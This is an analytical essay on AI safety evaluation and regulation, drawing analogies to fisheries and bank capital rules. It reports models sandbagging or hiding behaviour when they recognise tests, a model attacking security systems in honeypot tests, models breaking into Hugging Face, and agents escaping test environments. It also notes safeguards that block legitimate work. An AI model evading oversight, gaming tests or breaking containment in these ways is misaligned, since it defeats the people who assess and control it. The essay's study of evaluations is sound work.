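*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026), a machine-learning conference paper, proposes bank-style buffers for AI systems that developers use inside their own companies. These are often the most capable versions, and few rules cover them. The buffers would be restrictions such as tighter network isolation, fewer tools, slower expansion to new users and more independent audits.

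Three scores would determine how strict the restrictions are:

- **Effective compute-at-risk** multiplies the computing power used in training by ratings from 0 to 1 for the system's autonomy and for how many other systems and people it can affect.
- **Cumulative red-team hours** counts the time that experts have spent attacking the system, with more weight for independent testers and for those with deeper access.
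- **The alignment robustness score** rates from 0 to 1 how consistently the system refuses harmful requests, follows policy and limits its use of tools when conditions are hostile or unfamiliar.

Compute-at-risk mainly concerns potential harm, while red-team hours concern the strength of the evidence. When a company discloses little, assessors would put a wide range around the autonomy and reach ratings and use the upper end, so withholding information would put the company at a disadvantage.

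In Mehta's invented example, a research agent took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train and is rated 0.70 for autonomy and 0.15 for reach. Multiplying these three numbers gives a best estimate of 3.15 × 10²⁵, below an illustrative top tier that starts at 5 × 10²⁵. Using the upper ends of the rating ranges, 0.85 and 0.25, gives 6.4 × 10²⁵, which puts the agent in the top tier.

Uncertainty about the agent's reach is enough to put it in the top tier, though Mehta blames the result on the company's partial disclosure of which tools the agent can use. If full disclosure had confirmed the autonomy rating of 0.70, with reach still at its upper end, the score would be 5.25 × 10²⁵ and the agent would stay in the top tier. The company would therefore do better to resolve the uncertainty about reach first.

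Weighting also lowers the testing score in this example. Testers spent 1,680 hours on the agent, but after weighting these count as only 588, against an illustrative minimum of 1,000. The company's own team did 1,200 of the hours, and each counts as 0.3 of an hour because the team isn't independent. The company could make up the missing 412 with 412 hours from a fully independent institute with full access, or with about 1,370 more from its own team.

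Either way, the score would go up whatever the testers found. Mehta describes the weights as placeholders and wants a pilot to discount hours spent repeating earlier attacks, but even varied testing can miss a danger. Red-team hours measure effort, so they work more like the chemical factors than like a back-test. However, they have no equivalent of the chemical rule that companies must test the most sensitive organism.

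The robustness score does depend on results, but the example gives it as 0.62, with no range. Mehta notes elsewhere that some models can recognise a test and deliberately underperform. If a model can also behave better when it recognises a test, the score could be precise but too high.

The six banking mechanisms that Mehta adapts do not include back-testing. A bank's model makes a forecast every trading day, and supervisors can check it a trading day later. None of the three AI scores predicts an outcome that anyone could later check, so a regulator would have no record from which to set a multiplier.

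Mehta acknowledges that the framework could imitate banking's ratios and tiers without the conditions that make them work, and so give false assurance. Mehta proposes calibrating the scores through exercises in which one team simulates an attack and another responds. The exercises would measure how quickly people sort reports, how many fixes they adopt, how long a breach lasts and how well they disclose it. These measures would test the response to an incident, but would show little about whether systems that score above the illustrative robustness minimum of 0.75 cause less harm than those below it.

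## What different AI evaluations assume

A stock assessment can be precise and still wrong, for instance if scientists assume the wrong natural death rate for the fish. AI evaluations also rest on data assumptions, which are things that must be true for a test result to support the conclusion people draw from it.

Suppose a model fails a set of hacking exercises, and its developer concludes that it couldn't help criminals break into a company's network. The developer assumes that the exercises resemble real break-ins and that the testers brought out the model's best performance. If either is false, the model may be dangerous however many exercises it failed. A regulator sorting AI evidence into tiers would therefore have to examine these assumptions as well as the amount of testing.

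### Six kinds of evidence

The last column of the table shows how each kind of evaluation tends to mislead someone who is judging how dangerous a model is.

| Evaluation | What testers measure | Conclusion people draw | What has to be true | Usual direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated benchmarks | The share of set problems a model gets right, with a program doing the marking | How able the model is in that field | The problems resemble real work, the marking is sound, and the model hasn't seen the answers | Either way: leaked answers raise scores, while faulty marking or a poor set-up can lower them |
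| Long agent tasks | Whether a model with tools can finish jobs that take people minutes or hours | How much skilled work it could do alone | The jobs resemble real projects, and the human times are accurate | Either way: tidy tasks flatter the model, while weak elicitation holds it back |
| Randomised uplift trials | How often people succeed with the model and without it | How much it would help someone who wanted to do harm | The people, tasks and models resemble those in the real threat, and enough people succeed to allow a comparison | Model looks safer, if real attackers have more skill or newer models |
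| Expert red-teaming | What harmful uses or weaknesses experts can find | Whether attackers could find any | The experts are at least as skilled, well equipped and persistent as the attackers | Model looks safer |
| Tests of safeguards | How often refusals, filters and monitoring stop an attack | Whether they would hold after release | The attacks include the methods that real attackers would use | Model looks safer |
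| Tests of inclinations | What a model does when it has a chance to misbehave | Whether it would misbehave in real use | The model doesn't treat the test differently from real use | Model looks safer |

Four of the six tend to make a dangerous model look safer than it is. The west coast's P* formula makes no allowance for bias, so it would give too small a buffer for evidence like that.

### What makes a failed test reassuring

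Developers often argue that a model is safe because it did badly on tests of dangerous abilities. Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute set out what has to be true for that argument to work in *Declare and Justify* (2024).

First, the testers must have thought of every way the model could cause harm, because they won't test for a danger nobody has considered.

Evaluators must also have chosen good proxy tasks, which stand in for the harmful ones. Failure on a proxy is reassuring only if a model that can't do the proxy can't do the harmful task either. For example, a written exam on laboratory methods is a poor proxy for helping someone in a laboratory if a model that fails the exam can still spot mistakes in photographs of that person's work.

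Finally, the testers must have elicited the model's abilities well enough for the threat in question. For misuse, they only have to be better at eliciting those abilities than the people who might misuse the model. For a model acting on its own, they have to get close to the limit of what it can do, and Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way to show that they have. Such a model might also find a route to harm that no person would think of and that requires none of the skills that the proxy tasks test.

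Some models might be dangerous before release, because someone could steal them or they could escape their developers' control. Developers therefore also try to predict what the next model will be able to do. They look for precursors, which are lesser abilities that should appear before the dangerous one. For example, a model will probably manage basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door.

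Barnett and Thiergart list seven assumptions behind these forecasts. Three are versions of the ones above, applied to future threats and to precursors. The other four are new:

- The dangerous ability can't appear without the precursor.
- The gap between the two is large enough for testers to notice the precursor in time.
- The developer keeps track of everything that makes its models more capable, including better data and algorithms as well as more computing power.
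- The developer can turn that information into accurate forecasts.

Suppose a developer tests its models each time it doubles the computing power used in training, and the dangerous ability needs 1.5 times as much as the precursor. Both could then appear between two tests. More frequent testing would help only if the developer knew roughly how big the gap between the two abilities was, and Barnett and Thiergart know of no way to predict its size or even whether it exists.

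They think developers may be able to track the inputs. A good forecasting record would give some confidence in the forecasts, as it does for a bank's risk model. But no developer had such a record, and they may have only a few generations of AI models in which to build one before a dangerous model arrives.

### Faulty marking in a coding benchmark

Even the simplest of these assumptions, that answers are graded correctly, is hard to confirm, as SWE-bench Verified shows. The benchmark has 500 problems from real open-source software projects. A model reads a description of each problem and writes a fix, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. OpenAI built the set in 2024 by having three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 problems and discarding the faulty ones. Developers went on to use the scores widely as a measure of how well models could do software engineering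 on their own.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in about 82 of them (59.4%). Most often, the hidden tests required details that weren't in the problem description. In one case, the tests required a function named "get_annotation", so a correct fix that used any other name would fail.

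OpenAI audited only problems that o3 often failed, where faults were more likely, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 faulty problems are still 16% of the full set. A model that solved every problem except these would score about 84%, and the best reported score at the time was 80.9%. So the difference between two leading models might depend largely on problems that a competent programmer could fail.

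Other errors raised the scores. OpenAI found that every leading model it checked could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for some tasks, evidently because the models had seen parts of the benchmark in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them drew on release notes that described the required change.

Even a correctly marked fix may not be good enough to use. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three of these software projects to review AI-written fixes. The reviewers didn't know which fixes came from an AI. After adjusting for the reviewers' own inconsistency, METR found that they would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written fixes that passed the automated tests. Some of the rejected code didn't work properly or broke something else, and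 some fell short of the project's standards. The models had only one attempt and no feedback, so METR doesn't treat this result as a limit on what they could do. But a score of 60% is still poor evidence that a model can resolve 60% of real problems unaided.

METR also checked for good fixes that the tests had wrongly rejected, and found them for only one of 27 problems. That is far below OpenAI's rate, but OpenAI had selected problems that a strong model kept failing.

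OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited it too. The top score on its 731 public problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the problems are broken and withdraws the recommendation. An AI-assisted review counted 200 broken problems, and a review by engineers counted 249. Even if only 200 are broken, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least 56 of them.

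Some of those passes may be undeserved, because some of the benchmark's tests accepted incomplete fixes. Others may be the result of copying. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

### One model under two set-ups

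A score also depends on the software that connects the model to the test, often called a harness. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games whose rules and goals the player has to work out without instructions. Scores reflect how few moves a model needs compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, gives results for the same model in two harnesses.

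| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's harness also preserves Astra's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. Astra's best score was 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in OpenAI's. The harness mattered more than reasoning effort, since Astra scored higher with no reasoning effort in OpenAI's harness than with maximum effort in the standard one.

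OpenAI had complained about the standard harness before Astra came out. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same two features raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. The company has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support OpenAI's point. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard approach without any company's special settings keeps comparisons fair.

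Both positions are reasonable because the two harnesses suit different purposes. The standard one is better for comparing models from different companies, while OpenAI's is better for finding out what people could do with Astra, since they would have the same features. Comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the news site, like many others, had compared Astra's 99.9% on OpenAI's harness with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the standard one. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness.

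For a dangerous ability, the higher score matters more. If a regulator required stronger safeguards at 80% on some hacking test, a model with results like Astra's would score well below the threshold in one harness and far above it in the other. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an older example from a real security test. GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited only 5% of one type of software flaw. With better supporting software, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when given several attempts. Like Caputo and colleagues, Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do.

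### A laboratory trial with novices

Trials with people avoid some of these problems because they measure how much a model helps people in practice, rather than how well it answers questions. Leading models have outperformed experts on written biology tests. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models help beginners in a real laboratory.

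Researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave about half of them access to leading AI models and the internet. The others had only the internet. Over eight weeks in mid-2025, the participants worked without guidance on tasks that together modelled the steps for producing a virus. The researchers had the models' safety filters turned off, so the trial measured the help available from the models without those filters.

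Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could easily miss a real effect, so this result doesn't show that the models were no help. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%, and they calculated afterwards that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

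They pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have done anything from reducing the chance of success by about a quarter to more than doubling it. Participants with AI also tended to get further through the procedures, even when they didn't finish. These results suggest a modest benefit, though there may have been none.

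The trial's relevance also depends on how closely its participants resemble the people regulators worry about. They had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access to the models never uploaded an image. The models often gave them wrong DNA sequences, which a beginner might not notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. A more skilled or better-trained user might have got more help from the same models.

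Newer models have since come out, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The same trial with ten times as many people would have measured the help from mid-2025 models much more precisely, but it still wouldn't have shown how much a 2026 model helps.

However, the researchers in the trial supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the tasks, so even a participant who completed every task wouldn't have shown that they could do the whole job alone.

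### Attackers and safeguards

When expert red-teamers fail to find a dangerous use for a model, that is reassuring only if attackers would fail too. Barnett and Thiergart think red-teaming can in principle provide this reassurance, provided that the testers have advantages the attackers lack. A developer can give its testers a version of the model without safety training, or let them train the model further on dangerous tasks, while the public gets only monitored access. That advantage disappears if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) or somebody steals them.

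The same red-team result can be strong evidence about one threat and weak evidence about another. Skilled testers can probably outdo an amateur working alone, but they may not match a government's hackers. Those hackers' abilities are mostly secret, so it is hard to check the assumption that testers are as capable as they are.

Tests of safeguards also have to account for attackers who keep trying. Suppose a filter stops 99% of the attacks in a test. An attacker who makes 100 different attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once, and can then reuse whatever worked. Testing more known attacks would measure the 99% more precisely, but it would not show how well the filter stops a method that nobody has tried.

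### Models that recognise a test

Fish don't change their behaviour to influence a stock assessment, but an AI model may be able to tell that it is being tested, perhaps because the situation is too neat or resembles published tests, and may then act differently.

A model that recognises a test can appear safer than it is, whether the test measures ability or inclination. Barnett and Thiergart describe how a model might recognise a test of hacking skills and deliberately do badly, which could lead its developer to choose weak security. To test inclinations, evaluators sometimes use "honeypots", situations in which a model appears to have a chance to cause harm unnoticed. If the model takes the chance, they have found a problem, but if it doesn't, it may be trustworthy or it may have recognised the trap.

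Suppose a model breaks its rules in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of the tests, testers will see it break the rules in about 2% of them. With 100 tests, they might see anywhere from zero to about five violations. With 10,000, they could be confident that the rate in tests was close to 2%, but that would still be only a fifth of the rate in situations the model takes to be real.

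The error can also change as developers train the model further. If the model learned to recognise 95% of the tests, the measured rate would fall to 0.5%, and the developer might think its safety training was working. Comparing the two results would be misleading unless the testers also knew how often the model recognised the tests each time.

Further training can sometimes reveal abilities that a model has been hiding. Barnett and Thiergart think this might work where people can supply correct examples, as they can for known security flaws. It won't work for abilities that no person has, because there are no examples to train on. No one has an equivalent method for confirming that a model's good behaviour will continue outside the test.

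### Errors that a larger sample can't shrink

METR's tests of long agent tasks have both scatter and bias, and METR has tried to estimate the size of each. It estimates how long each task would take a skilled person, then the length of task that a model can complete half the time. According to METR (2026), the tests include about 230 tasks, and the choice of tasks alone often leaves the second estimate uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. More tasks would narrow that range.

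The human times are also rough, which biases the results. Suppose several tasks would take a skilled person eight hours, but METR lists some as four hours and others as 16. A model that can manage eight-hour tasks will pass the supposed 16-hour ones and get credit for more than it can do. METR expects this to inflate the results of the most capable models. One rough correction would lower them by about 30%, though METR can't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. Timing more people on each task would reduce the bias, but adding more tasks with equally rough times would not.

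Better timing still wouldn't show whether the tasks resemble real work. Most involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares the human standard to a new employee or freelancer who doesn't know the project. Someone who already knew the project might be much quicker. Results also differ between fields. When tasks involved using a computer by looking at the screen, the ones models could manage were 40 to 100 times shorter, according to METR (2026).

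Testers have to change the test to deal with most of the other biases. They can write new problems in private so that models haven't seen the answers, try several harnesses, or repeat a trial with current models and better-trained users. Each of these costs more than rerunning an existing benchmark, and a regulator who only counted tests would give developers no reason to pay for them.

### Justify or halt

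Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and justify each one. Outside experts would review the justifications. Developers could withhold details that might help attackers. Regulators could halt development if the evaluations revealed unacceptable danger, or if the justifications were missing or inadequate. For high-risk systems, the experts would have to judge that the assumptions held with "very high probability". Barnett and Thiergart don't give a number for this.

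*Declare and Justify* takes the view that nobody can yet justify several of the assumptions, so its proposal could halt a lot of work if applied strictly. The proposal would reverse the burden of proof, which the FAO's fishing guidelines stopped short of doing. It also has no equivalent of a buffer, which would let a developer proceed with extra caution when its assumptions are plausible but unproven.

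A justification can also be convincing but wrong. In 2024, OpenAI could have pointed out that three engineers had checked every problem in SWE-bench Verified. Outside experts might well have accepted that as a justification, yet at least 82 of the problems were faulty. The auditors knew where to look only because a stronger model had repeatedly failed to solve some of the problems.

In *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, Manheim is more tolerant of weak evidence, arguing that imperfect evaluations are far better than making policy with no evidence, as long as people understand what the testers did. Evaluators should report who tested what and how, including the model version and the tools it had, and several groups have published checklists for this. Manheim's position is closer to Barnett and Thiergart's than it looks, because they also want evaluations to go ahead when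 nobody can justify the assumptions. But they don't want developers to use the results as proof of safety.

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes a "Validity Case", in which assessors ask whether the measurements support a specific claim and which assumptions rule out other explanations. Completing a checklist would not be enough. Developers would supply evidence of what their system can do, and the organisations that use it would have to show that the evidence applies to their own setting.

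Unlike *Declare and Justify*, the proposal lets the standard of evidence vary with the decision. Assessors would consider how severe and reversible an error could be, who would suffer from it, and what the alternatives are. They could sometimes accept a decision without ruling out every other explanation. For example, a company might rely on a doubtful benchmark to choose a coding assistant it could replace next month, but not to decide to publish a model's weights, which it could never take back.

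## AI rules that add caution when tests are inconclusive

When tests can't rule out that a model has crossed a capability threshold, AI developers can already treat it as if it has and apply the safeguards meant for that level. This is called precautionary classification. It resembles the draft Caribbean fishing rule, which puts a stock in the stricter tier unless enough scientists agree that it belongs in the lenient one.

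The AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI have classified models in this way. The EU's code of practice for AI models instead requires a safety margin that reflects uncertainty. Neither approach has a formula like the one west coast fisheries managers use.

### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the protections it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It had released all its earlier models under the looser Level 2. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company had not yet determined whether the new model needed Level 3. Under its policy, a model gets the stricter protections if it reaches a capability threshold, or if Anthropic has not determined that it is sufficiently far below one.

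The threshold concerned help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* reports that the model hadn't technically passed it, but Anthropic couldn't rule out that it had. Anthropic did rule out the need for anything stricter than ASL-3. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had decided its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't need ASL-3, but had begun preparing the protections because it expected that later models might need them.

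Anthropic added filters that checked users' requests and the model's answers and blocked a narrow class of weapons information. It offered rewards to people who found ways around the filters. It also introduced more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights, including a limit on how fast data could leave its systems. The filters moderately increased the computing power required and sometimes blocked legitimate questions.

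Anthropic planned to keep testing the model and said it might remove or adjust the protections if the model turned out to be below the threshold. Better evidence could therefore lead to lighter safeguards, as it can in fisheries.

### OpenAI's first two cases

ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI treated it as "High" in biology and chemistry, a level that requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

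Only trials with people could have provided direct evidence. Hong and colleagues ran their laboratory trial that same summer, but it was too small to be conclusive. OpenAI would have had to wait a long time for a clear answer.

In June 2025, as its models approached the High level in biology, OpenAI had already outlined plans for stronger safeguards, more testing, work with outside experts and tighter security, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The new rating for ChatGPT agent put the safeguards for that level into effect.

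In February 2026, OpenAI treated a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High in cybersecurity. It again lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but couldn't rule it out. The rating triggered the safeguards for High cyber capability, which OpenAI has strengthened with each launch since, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

### GPT-6 Astra

The level above High is Critical. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems. It also qualifies if, given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets.

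On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, was Critical. Its evidence was expert assessments and internal tests from the previous few days, and it was still testing. It restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, tightened the protection of its weights, and paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet the new security requirements. Automated monitors began checking Astra's reasoning whenever it worked as an agent, including during training. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the new monitoring added about 20% to the computing required.

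OpenAI had another reason for this caution besides the inconclusive rating. In July, other OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the break-in and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for stronger safeguards. The company also paused some training for two weeks after the break-in. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much the rating alone would have changed what OpenAI did.

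By 1 September, OpenAI had enough evidence to rate Astra as Critical without qualification. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

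In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer running it. It also went from an ordinary user account to full control of an operating system.

Even the firm rating required some judgement. The first definition of Critical refers to "many" systems, and OpenAI's examples cover a browser engine, a browser and an operating system. Its framework doesn't say how many would be enough.

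OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cybersecurity abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards could also interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

The Critical rating therefore determined what safeguards Astra needed rather than whether OpenAI could release it. The release depended on evidence about those safeguards, and that evidence has its own weaknesses. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on other layers of protection to catch what gets through.

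OpenAI also set up honeypots, in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, though less so if it recognised the tests.

### Anthropic's numerical buffer

Anthropic had a more precise rule in an earlier policy, from 2023. It would test a model each time the model's "effective compute" had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in training methods. Anthropic aimed to set its warning tests so that a model would trigger them with one-sixth of the effective compute needed for the dangerous ability.

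Suppose a dangerous ability appears at 600 units of effective compute, so the warning should come at 100. A model with 99 units passes. The next test comes at 396 units, where the model triggers the warning, still well short of 600. The buffer was larger than the interval between tests, which left some room for the model to improve in other ways, such as through better tools.

This buffer covered growth between tests. Its size did not depend on the quality of the tests, so weaker evidence did not lead to more caution. It also required Anthropic to predict the gap between a warning sign and the danger, the difficulty that Barnett and Thiergart raised.

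Anthropic revised the policy in October 2024, keeping the fourfold trigger but extending the interval from three months to six. It replaced the sixfold buffer with a judgment about whether a model was far enough below a threshold, based on informal forecasts of how much the model might improve before the next round of tests. Anthropic applied this standard to Claude Opus 4.

The revision also affected Anthropic's 2023 promise to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* points out that the policy in force when Opus 4 came out had no public definition of ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and referred to the October 2024 revision. The version in force was 2.2, dated 14 May 2025, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), which compares developers' policies with the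 EU code.

Version 3 took effect on 24 February 2026 and reorganised the policy around published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported that Anthropic had also dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. That condition depends on Anthropic's competitive position rather than on how dangerous a model is or how good the evidence of that danger is.

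### The safety margin in the EU code

The European Commission published its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* in July 2025. The safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models, those that could cause what EU law calls systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers this chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure these models.

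Developers who sign the code must define risk tiers for each systemic risk. The tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. When developers decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must also leave a safety margin that reflects three kinds of uncertainty.

| Uncertainty about | Examples in the code | Closest equivalent in fisheries |
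|---|---|---|
| The source of the risk | The model becomes more capable after the assessment | The stock changes after the assessment |
| The assessment | Testers fail to bring out the model's full ability, or similar assessments have been inaccurate | The estimated limit is wrong |
| The safeguards | People get around the safeguards or switch them off | Boats catch more than the limit allows |

The list covers more than the P* formula does. It includes weak elicitation, a bias that the formula ignores. It also refers to the accuracy of similar assessments, which is promising because a developer could compare its conclusions about past models with what people later found those models could do, much as banks back-test their risk models.

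But the code doesn't specify how large the margin should be, only that it should be "appropriate for the systemic risk". The template that METR (2025) drew up for developers isn't much more specific, calling for "appropriate safety margins".

The code gives no figure for how much extra caution a developer should take when its elicitation was weak, though it does use numbers elsewhere. Developers must give the EU's AI Office at least five random samples from each relevant test, and the code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. It also specifies that security should withstand an attack by roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million.

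Developers must justify their margins in a report to the AI Office before a model goes on the market. They must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The public may see only a summary of this report. The office could compare the reports to find out whether developers with similar evidence leave similar margins.

The rule on outside testing comes closest to attaching a consequence to missing evidence. Developers must normally have independent experts evaluate a model. If they can't find anyone qualified after a proper search, they may go ahead, but they must account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. They choose how much more cautious to be.

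One of the code's opening principles invokes precaution where poor or missing data prevent a complete assessment. Under this principle, developers should consider trends in AI progress when they identify risks, but it includes no instruction to accept less risk when the data are worse.

### Borrowing evidence from a similar model

A developer can avoid some duties if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The appendices, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, list the conditions. The new model must not introduce any materially different way for the harm to happen. It must score no higher than the reference model on quick benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, though developers may disregard small increases that don't materially add to the risk. There must be no other reason to think the new model is more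 dangerous.

Under the code, a qualifying model doesn't need evaluations by outside experts, and its developer doesn't have to publish a summary of the model report. These exemptions resemble a rule in the Fish Stocks Agreement that lets states borrow a provisional limit from a similar, better-known stock, but the agreement requires extra monitoring in return.

Comparing two models can be more reliable than measuring either one alone, because faults in a benchmark's marking may affect both scores in much the same way. The comparison is less helpful if the newer model needs different tools, because the same set-up might then bring out the older model's full ability but not the newer one's.

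The reference model may also have weaker evidence behind it than the name suggests. It can qualify either because it went through the code's full assessment or because it was on the market before the code came out. In both cases, its developer must have enough information about it, and there must be no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. But an older model can qualify without anyone having shown that it was safe under the code's own procedure. A developer could then cite the absence of known problems with that model to justify lighter testing of the next.

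The code calls for a "sufficiently wide safety margin" here too, to cover measurement errors and gaps in what the developer knows about the reference model. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or meet all the code's requirements. In the meantime, a risk could remain poorly assessed.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Signing the code is voluntary. Developers can use it to show that they meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act, although following it isn't conclusive proof. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce those obligations. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

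The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of requests concerned safety and security, including outside evaluations and monitoring after release. If the information is inadequate, the office can test a model itself. The gap between its estimate and the developer's would then help show how large a margin should be.

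In November, while still reviewing the answers, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, this time about AI agents that had escaped from test environments. It asked how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said developers had been reporting incidents, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing.

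The margin should reflect, among other things, how accurate past assessments were, and neither developers nor the Commission can judge that without a good record of incidents. Each escape suggests that somebody overestimated how well a model was contained. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by mid-November the AI Office was briefing the act's advisory forum on its enforcement work and on recent incidents. Virkkunen said that the Commission could open investigations as a next step.

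The lack of a formula also makes enforcement more work, because AI Office staff would have to read and assess each developer's justification. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 developers. They warned that the EU's threshold, based on the computing power used in training, could soon cover hundreds of models, and recommended expanding the office's AI safety unit to 100 people.

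### How close these rules come to evidence tiers

Precautionary classification resembles an evidence tier in that poor evidence can lead to stricter treatment. But an AI developer either applies the safeguards for the next level or doesn't, whereas the west coast's cuts are graded.

Developers who say they "cannot rule out" a danger are also making an unstated choice about how much risk to accept. Suppose one developer thinks there is a 40% chance that its model has crossed a threshold, and another thinks the chance for its own model is 3%. Both could honestly say that they can't rule it out, and both would apply the same safeguards. A third developer, also at 3%, might decide that it can rule it out and apply none of them. Fisheries managers avoid this ambiguity by choosing P* openly. Anthropic and OpenAI have not published a probability at which they would consider a danger ruled out.

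The developer usually makes this judgement about its own evidence. It has no equivalent of the west coast's scientific committee, which the council can't overrule to allow a larger catch. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), an internal advisory group may review the company's decisions, with oversight from a committee of its foundation's board. The EU code requires developers to assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and independently checking risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) includes a checklist for doing so, but it covers only roles within the company.

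AI developers could benefit from poor testing. A fish stock with no survey goes into a low tier whether or not its managers are worried about it, but a developer that ran a few weak tests and found nothing could conclude that its model was safely below the threshold. Anthropic's policy guards against this on paper, because the stricter safeguards apply until the company has determined that they aren't needed. However, Anthropic still decides how much testing it must do to determine that.

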